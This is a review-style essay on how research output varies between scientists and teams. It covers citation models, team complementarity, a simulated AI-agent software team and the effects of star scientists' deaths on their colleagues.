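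Sinatra and colleagues describe p as the potential of a project that the scientist picks at random, and Q as her ability to turn that potential into citations. But Q by definition includes anything that consistently raises a person's citations, so if a physicist always picks better problems than her colleagues, her taste is part of Q, not p. The model therefore can't be used to tell whether high-Q scientists are better at choosing projects or at carrying them out.

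Q was fairly stable. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, it differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce. Estimating Q from a physicist's first 20 papers gave a range for her later h-index (the number h of her papers with at least h citations each) that contained the true value 71% of the time. With 50 papers, this rose to 81%. Ranking physicists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, h-index, best paper or number of papers.

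Productivity mattered less for someone with a low Q. A physicist with a Q of about 1.2 needs at least 100 papers before she can expect her best one to get 30 citations. A physicist with a Q of 10 and the same number of papers can expect her best one to get 250. Doubling the number of papers adds about 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

The model does not predict when the best paper will come or explain where Q comes from. The sample contains only people who stayed in physics, so it probably understates differences among everyone who starts a career.

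### Accumulated advantage and luck

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that recognition goes disproportionately to people who already have it, which he called the Matthew effect. Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, turned the idea into a probability model that has an inverse-square law as a limiting case. So a distribution like Lotka's could arise among equally able people.

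Suppose two equally able researchers have one paper each, and a journal publishes 98 more by the two of them, one at a time. Each researcher's chance of writing the next one equals her share of the papers so far. Every final split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so about half the time one researcher ends up with at least three times as many papers as the other. If a coin toss had decided who wrote each paper, a gap that large would almost never occur.

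*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* applies the same reasoning to the Q-model. In its model of citation copying, the chance of copying a citation to a paper rises with the logarithm of its author's total citations. An author who is lucky early on then keeps doing well and appears to have a high Q.

Some of the physics results count against a strong effect of this kind. If a breakthrough drew more attention to its author, her later papers should have more impact than her earlier ones. Sinatra and colleagues found no such change on average, though they acknowledge that other measures of impact might reveal one. But permanent advantages, such as a post at a famous university, would keep Q as stable as talent would.

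Careers may also have temporary good periods. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) proposes that a person's best works cluster in a streak, and finds that this model reproduces the Q-model's predictions about differences between scientists. The two models therefore fit the same comparisons across people, even though the Q-model treats ability as stable. The difference matters when hiring on recent success, because a streak is temporary.

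Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate momentum from permanent differences between people in software careers. They fitted the correlation in impact between packages that the same person published k places apart with the formula A + B × ρᵏ, where ρ measures how fast momentum fades. As k grows, the second term approaches zero and leaves A, the permanent part. Even that part, about a fifth of the persistence, may include visibility as well as skill. Other studies have found that GitHub reviewers accept contributions at different rates depending on the author's country and inferred gender.

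Ibrahim and Zaki also used these data to look for an effect of AI coding tools. If the tools helped weaker programmers most, the personal factor should matter less after the release of ChatGPT, and if they multiplied existing advantages, it should matter more. After allowing for people getting older, they estimated a change of +0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.23, which includes sizeable changes in either direction. Measuring a package's impact also takes at least two years, so the result is weak evidence about the much more capable tools of 2026.

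Prizes offer a way to check Q without relying directly on citations. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, calculated a correlation of only 0.19 between Q and winning a Nobel Prize, and concluded that a high Q reflects marketing ability more than better work. Q could still be the best of the five rankings, since the other four could be worse. Also, an ordinary correlation with such a rare event cannot be high. If 1% of scientists won and they were exactly the 1% with the highest Q, the correlation would be about 0.27, so how much 0.19 counts against Q depends on how Simkin calculated it.

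*The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel* (2021) splits Q into true achievement and a factor unrelated to it, which could be luck or marketing. It notes that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is not among the 100,000 most-cited scientists. That is good evidence against using citations to compare a mathematician with a biologist, but weaker evidence against using Q to compare physicists, who have similar citation habits. Prizes are also an imperfect standard, because fame may influence the committees.

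Accumulated advantage can also add to the effect of skill. If the abler of two researchers is slightly more likely to succeed first, and success brings money and students, her output may rise faster than her skill. She does produce more, but some of the resources would otherwise have gone to other people, so the field gains less than a comparison of the two careers suggests.

### How much of the difference is predictable

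A laboratory deciding whom to hire needs to know how much better the best candidates are likely to be, and this difference may be much smaller than the differences between their careers in hindsight. Max Daniel and 80,000 Hours' Benjamin Todd emphasized this distinction in a review of how much performance differs between people. They think it is useful to ask what share of total output to expect from the small fraction of people who look most promising in advance.

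The Q-model gives a rough idea of the gap. Sinatra and colleagues estimated the variance of the logarithm of luck at 0.93, and of the logarithm of Q at 0.21. Q therefore accounts for only about 18% of the variation between papers. For a lognormal distribution, the share held by the top 1% is Φ(σ − 2.33), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Applied to their estimates, it gives the following shares:

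| What is ranked | Variance of the logarithm | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, by citations received | 1.14 | 10% |
| Physicists, by number of papers times Q | 0.72 | 7% |
| Physicists, by Q alone | 0.21 | 3% |
| Physicists, by a forecast that captures half the variation in Q | 0.11 | 2% |

The top 1% of papers receive about 10% of the citations, but a funder who knew every physicist's Q exactly and paid each for one paper could expect the 1% of physicists with the highest Q to receive only 3%. Daniel and Todd cite a meta-analysis in which the top 1% of workers in less complex jobs, such as cooks and mail carriers, produced 3% to 3.7% of the total output. The 7% figure for whole careers is higher because productive physicists also tend to have a slightly higher Q, but a funder learns how many papers someone writes only as her career unfolds. A sample that included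 people who left physics early would presumably show larger differences.

One reader of the review objected that "heavy-tailed" is a misleading label, because a lognormal is mathematically heavy-tailed even when it is nearly indistinguishable from a bell curve. If the variance of the logarithm is 0.1, the top 1% hold 2.2% of the total, and if it is 1, they hold about 9%. Todd had said that multiplying two normally distributed factors, such as intelligence and effort, can produce heavy tails. The reader simulated this for two factors with the spread of IQ scores, and the top 1% held only 1.6%. So a multiplicative process does not by itself make a few people much more valuable than the rest. The result also depends on the number of factors and the spread of each.

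Others objected that the review's examples measured popularity. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author on the list, but that does not make them 25 times as good. Citations have the same problem because researchers often cite one paper on a topic even if the next best is almost as good. One reader asked whether a scientist with a thousand more citations is worth a thousand times the funding when a slightly weaker scientist would have produced nearly the same work.

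Daniel replied that the right measure depends on the decision. Salaries might sensibly reward what people control, but somebody trying to do good cares about the final effect, whether it came from talent or luck. This answers only part of the objection, because if the field would have learned the same thing from the next best paper, the top author's citations overstate her effect as well as her skill.

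The discussion also covered whether anyone can predict success. Todd thought that outcomes among the top 1% to 5% of startups were mostly luck, but that many things distinguish those startups from the rest. Another reader cited data from a Canadian programme that rated inventions for their inventors. Of the inventions rated highest, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those rated lowest. The programme seemed less able to distinguish between inventions in the middle. Inventions are easier to judge than people because the idea already exists when the assessor sees it.

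Daniel pointed out that a prediction method that favors typical candidates may do worse than a lottery when output is very unequal, because the average is then well above the median. By the career figures in the table, physicists' expected citations average 1.4 times the median, so a committee that reliably chose people near the median would do about 30% worse than one that drew names at random.

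### What a test of returns to skill needs

None of these career studies tests whether output rises faster than skill. The Q-model makes a paper's impact proportional to Q, but it calculates Q from the citations themselves. Suppose Q equals some underlying skill raised to the power r. The observed spread in Q could then come from a 46% spread in skill with r = 1 (proportional returns), a 23% spread with r = 2, or a 6% spread with r = 8. All three would produce the same citations, so only a separate measure of skill could tell them apart.

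Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad are one possible measure of skill, because people earn them before their research careers begin. Daniel and Todd used the correlation between these scores and later prizes as an example of predictable success. A correlation shows that output rises with skill, but not whether it rises more than in proportion. Test scores have no natural zero, so a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the skill of a score of 20. Squaring every score would change the apparent returns even though each person's skill and output stayed the same.

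A better measure would use natural units, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that someone finds in an experiment, or the time she takes to reproduce a known result. The test would then compare the logarithms of skill and output. Returns are superlinear if people who are 10% better on the measure produce more than 10% more research. Noise in the measure would still lower the estimated slope. If r is 2 and half the variation in measured skill is noise, the estimate of r falls to 1, and superlinear returns look proportional. If people who score better also get better colleagues and more computers, that would raise the estimate.

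Giving everyone the same problem and the same resources would remove the second bias. Chen and colleagues came fairly close to measuring output this way when they collected ideas from 28 safety researchers and scored them on common benchmarks. Adding a separate skill test for each participant would let that design measure returns to skill, although only for proposing methods within eight hours. The skill test would be hard to design because it would have to capture research taste as well as speed, and taste may take years to show in results.

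## Whether a team's weakest or strongest member predicts its result

A physicist's Q is calculated from the citations of every paper she co-wrote, regardless of what her coauthors contributed. So it can't show whether a paper by one strong and one weak author is cited as much as the strong author's other work, as little as the weak author's, or somewhere in between. Answering that requires estimating each author's quality and how coauthors' qualities combine at the same time.

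### What papers and patents show

*Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) uses 24 million research papers and 3.9 million patents to estimate how a team's impact depends on the individual impact of its members. It gives each person a citation index, which is the expected impact of their solo work. A team's expected impact is the generalized mean of its members' indices, multiplied by an advantage that depends on team size. Each field has its own ρ, the parameter that sets where the mean falls between the lowest and highest index on the team.

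Solo papers give each person's index in this formula. Joint papers by people with equal indices give the team advantage, because every generalized mean of two equal numbers is that same number. Joint papers by people with unequal indices then give ρ. For example, if two-person teams have an advantage of 2.05 and people with indices of 20 and 2 write a paper together, the ordinary mean predicts an impact of about 23 and the minimum predicts about 4.

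Many people never publish alone, so the method infers their indices from the papers they write with different coauthors. Similarly, a shopper could work out each item's price from several receipts that show only totals, provided the baskets differ.

In every field, ρ was below 1, so improving a weaker member raised the expected result more than improving a stronger one by the same amount. The median ρ was −1.49 for papers and −0.95 for patents, which correspond to elasticities of substitution of 0.40 and 0.51. The harmonic mean, where ρ is −1, falls between the two medians. Two-person teams had a median advantage of 2.05 for papers and 1.44 for patents.

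With the medians for papers, researchers with indices of 20 and 2 can expect their joint paper to have an impact of about 6.4. That is about three times what the weaker one achieves alone and a third of what the stronger one does. Replacing the stronger researcher with one whose index is 200 would raise the expected impact only to 6.5, while an improvement in the weaker one's index from 2 to 4 would raise it to 12.3.

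If two researchers have an index of 20 and two have an index of 2, matched pairs produce papers with a total impact of about 45, while mixed pairs produce about 13. Kremer's prediction that people of similar skill end up working together rests on this pattern, and Ahmadpoor and Jones found that teams in all fields tend to form among people with similar citation indices.

These totals don't account for working time. If the four researchers each wrote a paper alone, the total impact would be 44, almost the same as for the two matched pairs. So if a joint paper takes each author as long as a solo one, even the best pairing gains almost nothing. The advantage is smaller for patents, so a matched pair does better than two inventors working alone only if a joint patent takes each inventor less than 72% as long as a solo one.

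A strong researcher also has reason to be selective about coauthors. By the medians for papers, a coauthor improves the expected impact of her next paper only if the coauthor's index is at least 35% of her own, and for patents the threshold is 53%. A researcher with an index of 20 who writes with a student at 2 gives up expected impact on that paper, but she may be training someone whose index will later rise, or getting a paper written that she had no time to write herself.

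### The estimate for AI research

The supplement to Ahmadpoor and Jones's paper lists ρ for individual fields. For "Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence" it is about −102, which effectively means taking the minimum of the team members' values. Two neighboring fields have much more ordinary values of ρ. The table shows what each ρ implies for a pair of unequal researchers, before multiplying by the team advantage.

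| Field | ρ | σ | Indices of 20 and 10 | Indices of 20 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median for papers | −1.49 | 0.40 | 13.0 | 3.1 |
| Median for patents | −0.95 | 0.51 | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Artificial Intelligence | −102 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| Software Engineering | −0.96 | 0.51 | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Theory and Methods | −0.67 | 0.60 | 13.6 | 4.2 |

Taken literally, the AI estimate means that a researcher with an index of 20 adds no more to a weak colleague's paper than another weak colleague would. But many other fields also have estimates of ρ close to −100, which suggests that the data don't determine the value precisely. Once ρ is very negative, changing it barely affects the predictions. For indices of 20 and 10, the mean is 10.4 at ρ = −20 and 10.1 at ρ = −100. A procedure that searches for the best-fitting value can therefore move far into negative values before it stops.

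A harmonic mean is even harder to distinguish from a minimum when team members are similar. If two authors have indices of 20 and 18, the prediction is 18.9 at the median for papers and 18.1 at −102. This 4% difference is tiny compared with the effect of luck on a single paper. Sinatra and colleagues estimated that in physics, a paper whose luck is one standard deviation better than usual gets about 2.6 times the citations. Distinguishing the two therefore requires large numbers of clearly unequal teams, which are relatively rare because people tend to choose similar coauthors.

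The AI figure is therefore weak evidence that the field works differently from the rest of computer science. It is consistent with weak members mattering at least as much in AI as elsewhere, but it can't show how much more. The papers also date from 1945 to 2005, before deep learning dominated AI and when alignment research barely existed. The median across fields is a better starting estimate for a present-day safety team, though it is also rough.

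### Other reasons a weak coauthor might go with a weak paper

Ahmadpoor and Jones present their method as a way to describe citation impact. Their estimates show which papers did well, but several processes could produce the same pattern without the weaker author holding anyone back.

Choice of topic is one factor, because even within a field some topics attract many more citations than others. Suppose an able specialist has an index of 2 because she works on a rarely cited topic. If a well-known researcher joins her for one paper on that topic, the paper will probably get few citations too. Under the formula, the specialist's low index accounts for this, although she may be the better scientist of the two.

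Another confounder is the choice of project. A senior researcher may keep her most promising idea for a paper with her strongest colleagues and give a student a safer one to learn on. The student's paper then has less impact because the idea was less promising. Moving the student to the better project might do little harm, but we can't tell from the data because nobody assigned coauthors or projects at random. Deaths of leading scientists come closer to an experiment because nobody chose their timing, but they remove a team's strongest member rather than its weakest.

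If readers notice a paper because a famous person wrote it, the strongest author should have more influence on citations than on quality. This would bias estimates of ρ upwards, so quality could depend more on weaker members than the estimates suggest. Authorship customs could bias the estimates in either direction, because the formula gives every listed author the same weight, although some did very little and others who did a lot aren't listed.

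People who publish only once make ρ harder to estimate. Suppose a researcher with an index of 20 writes a paper with a student who never publishes again, and the paper's impact is only 5. With ρ at −1.49, an index of 1.6 for the student fits this result exactly, even if the paper just had bad luck. With the ordinary mean, no index for the student would fit, because the senior author alone brings the expected impact to at least 20.5. Unlucky papers of this kind therefore make low values of ρ look better. Very successful papers make them look worse, because at −1.49 this researcher's joint papers can't have an expected impact above about 65, however good her coauthor is. Which effect is larger depends on how the estimation weights hits and failures.

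Ahmadpoor and Jones partly answer the worry that the indices merely reflect luck. Their index predicted the impact of out-of-sample papers and patents more accurately than existing measures of individual impact did, and it was better at identifying which scholars had been elected to the US National Academy of Sciences. An index that mostly reflected luck would do badly at both. But these tests support taking coauthors into account more than they support any particular value of ρ, and an index that reflected a person's usual topic would also pass the first test.

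### Tests that use a different measure

In *Teams*, the economist Stéphane Bonhomme also follows people as they move between teams, but he sorts them into a small number of types instead of giving each person her own index. This makes better use of data on people with only a few papers or patents, but it treats everyone in a type as the same. One of his models adds up the members' contributions. Another lets the value of one member depend on the others' types, and with it he found that strong collaborators complement each other, among both economists and inventors.

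As with tasks, this kind of complementarity doesn't make the weakest member a bottleneck. Suppose a strong pair produces 10, a mixed pair 5 and a weak pair 2. One strong pair and one weak pair then produce 12 in total, while two mixed pairs produce 10, but a mixed pair still produces two and a half times as much as a weak one.

Lerner and Hâncean (2021), in *Micro-level network dynamics of scientific collaboration and impact*, tested whether teams do worse when their members' past success is unequal. They used more than 350,000 papers in physics, medicine and social science by researchers based in the European Union. One of their models estimates how likely any given group of scientists is to publish together. A second estimates how many citations a group's papers get relative to other papers from the same discipline and time. Both can use the same explanatory variables, including the members'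 past success individually and together, and how much their past success differed.

Their unit of analysis is the whole group rather than the pair, because a network of pairs looks the same whether three scientists write one paper together or each pair of them writes a separate paper. Both cases form a triangle in the network, and a single paper with 100 authors adds 161,700 of them, which would hide any real tendency of people to work with their colleagues' colleagues.

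In physics and in social science, papers by groups with more unequal past success had lower impact. The measure covers only the authors' work before the paper came out, so an unlucky paper can't lower the record used to explain its impact. That removes the technical difficulty with one-time authors, but authors' choices of topics, projects and partners could still produce the pattern.

The finding is also weaker than the claim about the harmonic mean. A team with indices of 20 and 2 has the same ordinary mean as a team with two members at 11, so if inequality lowers impact at a given average, this shows only that ρ is below 1. With ρ at 0.5, for example, the weaker member is not a bottleneck, yet the unequal team still scores 8.7, compared with 11 for the equal team. Lerner and Hâncean's result therefore agrees with Ahmadpoor and Jones about the direction of the effect but does not confirm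 its size.

A star inventor can raise a team's impact even where weaker members matter more. *Two sides of the same coin*, a study of patent teams, found that having a star was associated with higher technological impact, after adjusting for team size, year and industry, but also with lower novelty. Using the medians for patents, two inventors who both have an index of 8 would produce a joint patent with an expected impact of 11.5, and replacing one of them with a star at 20 raises it to 16.5. The star helps a lot here because her colleague is reasonably good. Stars may also attract better colleagues, in which case part of the gain comes from the rest of the team.

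Studies of sports teams have found similar patterns. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which adding top talent improved a team's results up to a point and then harmed them. The turning point depended on how much the players relied on each other. The paper also cites panel data on professional basketball teams in which extra talent stopped helping beyond a certain amount. These studies concern the number of stars rather than the quality of the worst player, but neither pattern would appear if team results were the sum of individual talents.

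### Who leads and who supports

The generalized mean treats coauthors as interchangeable, so its prediction would stay the same if the person who chose the question and the person who prepared the samples swapped quality scores. In practice, coauthors do different work, and many journals now require them to state who did what.

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, collected 89,575 such statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* and grouped the activities that the same people tend to do. They called one group leading roles, which included conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. Performing experiments, collecting data and analysing it formed one supporting group, and commenting, discussing and editing formed another. They measured how flat a team is by the share of its authors in leading roles. A team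 of five with two leaders scores 0.4, about the average for these journals.

Most papers have no contribution statement, so they trained a model to recognize leading authors from other information and applied it to 16.4 million papers. The model's predicted share of leaders correlated at 0.66 with the true share, so it captured a little under half of the variation.

Flat teams were more likely to combine ideas in unusual ways and less likely to develop existing lines of work. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. In hierarchical teams, the leaders published more and the supporting authors less. Much of this held when the same person moved between teams of the same size, so the pattern is not only due to some people liking both flat teams and original ideas. Xu, Wu and Evans still describe the causal relationship as unclear. They suggest that an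 organisation might get some of the benefit of flat teams by giving more people leading roles, without hiring or firing anybody.

If they are right, a team member may look weak partly because they have a narrow job. But the model relies on authors' past records to identify leaders, including their career length, publications and citations. A team of several people with strong records may therefore look flat, and a team with one star and four beginners may look hierarchical, regardless of who made the decisions. The analysis adjusts for team size and career age but not for the coauthors' citation records. Some of the apparent advantage of flat teams could therefore come from having no weak members, an advantage that Ahmadpoor and Jones would also predict.

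Zhao and colleagues used only contribution statements and reached a different conclusion about originality. They studied more than 140,000 papers published in Public Library of Science (PLOS) journals from 2007 to 2015, and counted the share of authors who had "conceived and designed the experiments". Citations over five years rose with this share up to a point and then fell. Papers with more such authors also tended to be less disruptive.

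Both studies use the same measure of disruption. It takes the number of later papers that cite a paper but not its references, subtracts the number that cite both, and divides by the number that cite either. Suppose seven later papers cite only the new paper, three cite it along with its references, and ten cite only the references. The score is (7 − 3)/20, or 0.2. A high score means that later researchers tend to cite the paper without citing the work it built on.

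Part of the disagreement may come from what the two studies count. Zhao and colleagues look at who helped conceive the experiment, while Xu, Wu and Evans count seven activities, including writing and supervising. A committee that designs an experiment together might settle on a cautious version, even if it helps to have several people interpret the results. The samples also differ, because about three quarters of Zhao and colleagues' papers are in clinical medicine or biomedical research, and they dropped every paper whose authors had all done everything, which removes the flattest teams. Yet the data overlap, since about two thirds of the contribution statements behind the flat-teams study come from *PLOS ONE*. Because such similar data led to opposite results, neither study is a firm basis for organising a laboratory.

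The citation results are easier to reconcile. A five-year count falls within the period in which Xu, Wu and Evans found that flat teams receive fewer citations, and both studies find that teams with a very high share of leaders tend to have lower early impact. If the pattern carries over from biology and medicine at all, a safety team that needs results within a year or two might prefer a clearer hierarchy than a team working on a new theory.

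### Replacing one agent in a software team

It is easier to test how an incompetent member affects a team with AI agents than in a real company, which would not deliberately hire one. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a simulated software company. Five agents worked in a fixed sequence. A product manager analysed the requirements, an architect designed the system, a project manager scheduled the work, an engineer wrote the code and a tester looked for defects. The completion rate was based on six functions that the finished program should have.

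The researchers first filled all five team roles with the same language model, testing ten models of different ability ten times each. Teams using the best model completed the whole project, and teams using somewhat weaker models completed part of it. Below that level, completion fell to about zero. The weakest of these failing teams wrote very little. The strongest wrote a lot of code that didn't work, and they looked efficient because they used few words per line of code.

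Xu and colleagues then took a team that ran entirely on the strong model, Qwen Plus, and switched one agent at a time to a weaker model, Qwen1.5 32b. A weak engineer ruined the project, and the team produced useless code at an apparently good rate. A weak architect raised costs a lot and significantly reduced the completion rate. Weak managers did varying amounts of damage. A weak tester lowered the completion rate but made the team cheaper and faster, since it found fewer defects and sent less work back to the engineer.

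All five of these teams had four strong members and one weak one. Any formula that treats members alike, such as an ordinary mean, a harmonic mean or a minimum, would predict the same result for all five, but their results were very different. The effect of a weak member can therefore depend more on her role than on how weak she is, and an average over millions of papers would hide this.

The team did worse with several weak agents than with only one of them. Xu and colleagues found that multiplying the separate effects predicted the combined result well. For example, using invented figures, if a weak product manager cuts completion to 80% of normal and a weak architect cuts it to 70%, multiplying predicts 56% for the two together, whereas a weakest-link rule predicts 70%. This matches Kremer's multiplication rather than a strict minimum. The separate effects were measured by replacing one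 agent at a time, so the combined results were a real test of the prediction.

The completion rates are a weaker test of this than they appear. Teams gained weak members in a fixed order, with the engineer fourth. A weak engineer alone brings completion to about zero, so the product and the minimum are both about zero for any team that has one. So only the teams with two or three weak members can distinguish between the rules on this measure.

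The experiment also leaves out most of the ways people compensate for a weak colleague. The agents kept to their roles, so the architect could not fix the engineer's code and nobody could hand a difficult part to a better agent. Human teams do both, which should make them less fragile than this one. The experiment also used only one pair of strong and weak models, both far behind the best models of 2026, and writing a small program is a more clearly defined task than most research.

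The finding about the weak tester is the most likely to carry over to AI safety research. The tester saved money by letting defects through, which raised the team's efficiency score. A laboratory that judges its groups by the number of experiments they finish would likewise reward a careless reviewer, and would discover the problem only when somebody relied on the results.

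## What happens when an outstanding researcher joins, leaves or dies

Economists have used the sudden deaths and government expulsions of leading scientists to measure how much researchers depend on an outstanding colleague. In these cases, researchers lose the colleague for reasons unrelated to how well their work was going. Nobody can replace one member of a real research group and leave the others alone, as an experimenter can with AI agents in a simulated company, but these losses sometimes come close.

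### What a sudden loss can measure

Outstanding researchers choose able partners and promising projects, which makes it hard to isolate their effect on their partners' work. A sudden death avoids this problem because it removes the researcher without changing who the partners were.

The star's coauthors might have published more or less even without the death, so economists compare them with similar people whose own star coauthor survived. Suppose the coauthors of the star who died go from 10 papers a year to 9, while the comparison group goes from 10 to 9.5. The death then accounts for a loss of half a paper a year, or about 5%.

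Studies that rely on deaths and emigration measure a researcher's effect on other people, not the value of her own work. When she dies, her own papers stop, but the data can't show whether somebody else would have made the same discoveries. These studies also can't divide the credit for joint work. If two researchers produce 10 units of output together and would each produce 3 alone, the death of either one lowers output by 7. Crediting each of them with 7 would add up to 14, more than the 10 they produced together. *Stars in Their Constellations* (Mindruta, Bercovitz and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism.

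Arrivals are harder to interpret than deaths because departments choose whom to hire and when. Mindruta and colleagues cite research in which departments that hired a star then attracted other strong researchers. A department that was already improving might have attracted both the star and the later hires, so a study must rule that out before crediting the star. They also cite evidence that top performers who change firms suffer less if they bring teammates along, which suggests that part of a star's performance depends on colleagues.

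### Coauthors of life scientists who died

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors, all faculty members at US medical schools, and matched nearly all of them to coauthors of living eminent scientists with similar ages, publication records and histories of collaboration. They weighted each paper by how often other papers cite its journal.

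After a star's death, her coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group, or by 5.3% when papers written with the star were excluded. The loss grew over time, became statistically significant after three or four years, and showed no sign of recovery. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors took a few years to use up the star's last ideas, and that grants lasting three to five years delayed the effect. When they assigned made-up dates of death to the comparison group, they found no effect.

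An 8.2% loss is small for one person, but the average star had 47 coauthors. If each of them loses that much, their combined loss is about what four of them produce. This overstates the loss somewhat, because a paper written by several of the coauthors is counted more than once.

Most of these coauthors were not working with the star when she died. The median coauthor had written one paper with her, and on average the last joint paper was nine years old. So the loss can't come only from unfinished joint projects. To find other causes, Azoulay and colleagues checked which coauthors lost most. The percentages below combine the estimates they report for each group.

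| Coauthors | Fall in output | Compared with | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more papers with the star | 9.7% | One or two papers | 7.3% |
| A joint paper in the last three years | 10.3% | No recent joint paper | 8.3% |
| Same institution as the star | 4.9% | Elsewhere | 8.8% |
| Former trainee of the star | 3.0% | Not a trainee | 8.2% |
| Star in the top quarter for funding | 9.2% | Less well-funded star | 6.8% |
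| Star in the top quarter for citations | 11.0% | Less cited star | 3.3% |
| Most similar research topics (top quarter) | 16.6% | Less similar topics | 6.5% |

Neither close and recent coauthors nor coauthors of well-funded stars lost more than others by a statistically significant margin. The first group should have lost much more if the star mainly contributed a skill that her current projects needed, and the second should have lost more if she mainly provided money and contacts. Losses differed most clearly by research topic, which is why Azoulay and colleagues think coauthors lost a source of ideas. Consistent with this, *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* found that the collaboration networks of people who had worked with a star who died suddenly developed in the same way as those of people whose star was still active, so a shortage of new collaborators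 probably doesn't explain the loss.

The evidence for ideas over skills is weaker than it looks in the table. Azoulay and colleagues made about a dozen comparisons of this kind, and only the one for topics was significant at the usual 5% level. If the comparisons were independent, there would be nearly an even chance of at least one reaching that level by luck. The estimate for the closest coauthors is also very imprecise. They could have done anywhere from 15% worse to 11% better than casual coauthors. The study therefore does not rule out a large loss of skills in close partnerships, which are only about one in twenty of the pairs.

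The figures also compare losing a star with keeping her, so they don't show how much it matters that she was a star. Coauthors of the less cited stars lost only about 3%, which was not statistically different from zero. According to Mindruta and colleagues, a 2012 study by Oettl compared the deaths of stars with the deaths of other researchers and found that the quality of surviving coauthors' output fell by 14% to 16% more after a star's death. This is a better test of whether a colleague's quality matters. But Oettl's definition of a star included helpfulness to others as well as productivity, so helpfulness may explain part of the effect.

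### Outsiders who enter the field

Stars affect people other than their coauthors. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers everyone who published in the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died, about half of them after a long illness. An algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine defined each subfield by finding papers similar to those the star had recently led. It compared keywords, titles and abstracts, so a paper could be included even if its authors had never cited or met the star. The comparison group was similar subfields whose stars had not died.

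After a star researcher died, her collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and people who had never worked with her published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the subfield's total output rose by around 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Both effects grew over time, and research grants followed the same pattern. The 20.7% drop is much larger than the 8% in the earlier study because it counts only papers in the star's subfields, and some collaborators may have moved to publishing on other topics.

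The outsiders' additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They addressed the subfield's main topics but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and most did not build on the star's work. The outsiders were mostly new to the subfield rather than the star's established rivals. Their papers tended to add new approaches alongside the existing ones rather than overturn earlier findings.

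This suggests that a living star can keep others out of her field. She probably doesn't do so by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a federal grant panel and another three had edited a journal. The increase occurred mainly in subfields that had lost an especially eminent star, so Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Outsiders also seemed to enter less often where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or where researchers in the subfield mostly worked with each other. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, and they are correlations, since eminent stars were not assigned to subfields at random.

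Science as a whole may not gain when a star dies, because the people who entered the subfield did not publish more in total and so wrote less on other topics. The biggest increases in new papers were in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum in her last years, and she may have contributed far more earlier. The study also can't measure what her field would have looked like if she had never worked in it.

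### Scientists expelled from Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed people with a Jewish grandparent, and people it considered politically unreliable, from public posts. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the dismissals to study the students and colleagues who stayed behind.

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) examines doctoral students in mathematics. About 18% of German mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, and some universities lost far more than others. Waldinger found that a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10. The student's chance of ever being cited rose by 16 points. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), students whose supervisors had been highly cited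 suffered most. A well-known supervisor can also help with introductions and recommendations, so these figures may reflect more than how much the students learned.

Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) reached a very different result for established scientists. He followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. Some departments lost more than half of their researchers and others lost none, so he could compare the people who remained in each. Losing colleagues in the same department had no detectable effect on their productivity, even when those colleagues were outstanding or worked in the same specialization.

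By contrast, a 2009 version of the paper reported a strong effect among coauthors, wherever they worked, although the abstract of the published article mentions only the result for departments. Another version suggests that students and professors differ because young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their own university, so they depend more on the people around them.

A departure can also have effects that cancel out. When an eminent colleague leaves, the others may lose her ideas but gain her laboratory space, students or influence in the department. Azoulay and colleagues found that working at the same institution made no difference, but they warn that an institution might compensate the people nearby for their loss. So a net effect of zero within departments doesn't mean that colleagues learned nothing from each other.

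Borjas and Doran studied Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, and Mindruta and colleagues briefly report that the collaborators left behind became less productive. Mindruta and colleagues describe Waldinger's 2012 article in the same way, although its main result is that department colleagues were unaffected. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied inventors whose co-inventor had died. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin adopted a safeguard from that study, which accounts for changes around the date of death that would also have happened in the comparison group.

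### Whether the star or the team is harder to replace

Mindruta and colleagues compared stars with their teams directly, without relying on deaths. They used all 555 collaborations that reported an invention to one US research university between 1988 and 1999. They classified 30 of the 248 scientists who led these projects as stars, because their recent citations put them in the top 5%. The stars led 105 of the collaborations.

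They first used data on who chose whom to estimate how much value each pairing of a leader and a team would create. They assumed that people choose partners sensibly, so that two actual pairs create more in total than they would if the leaders swapped teams. They found that leaders and teams benefit from having similar aims and overlapping (but not identical) expertise. Prominent leaders also benefited from teams whose members had worked together before.

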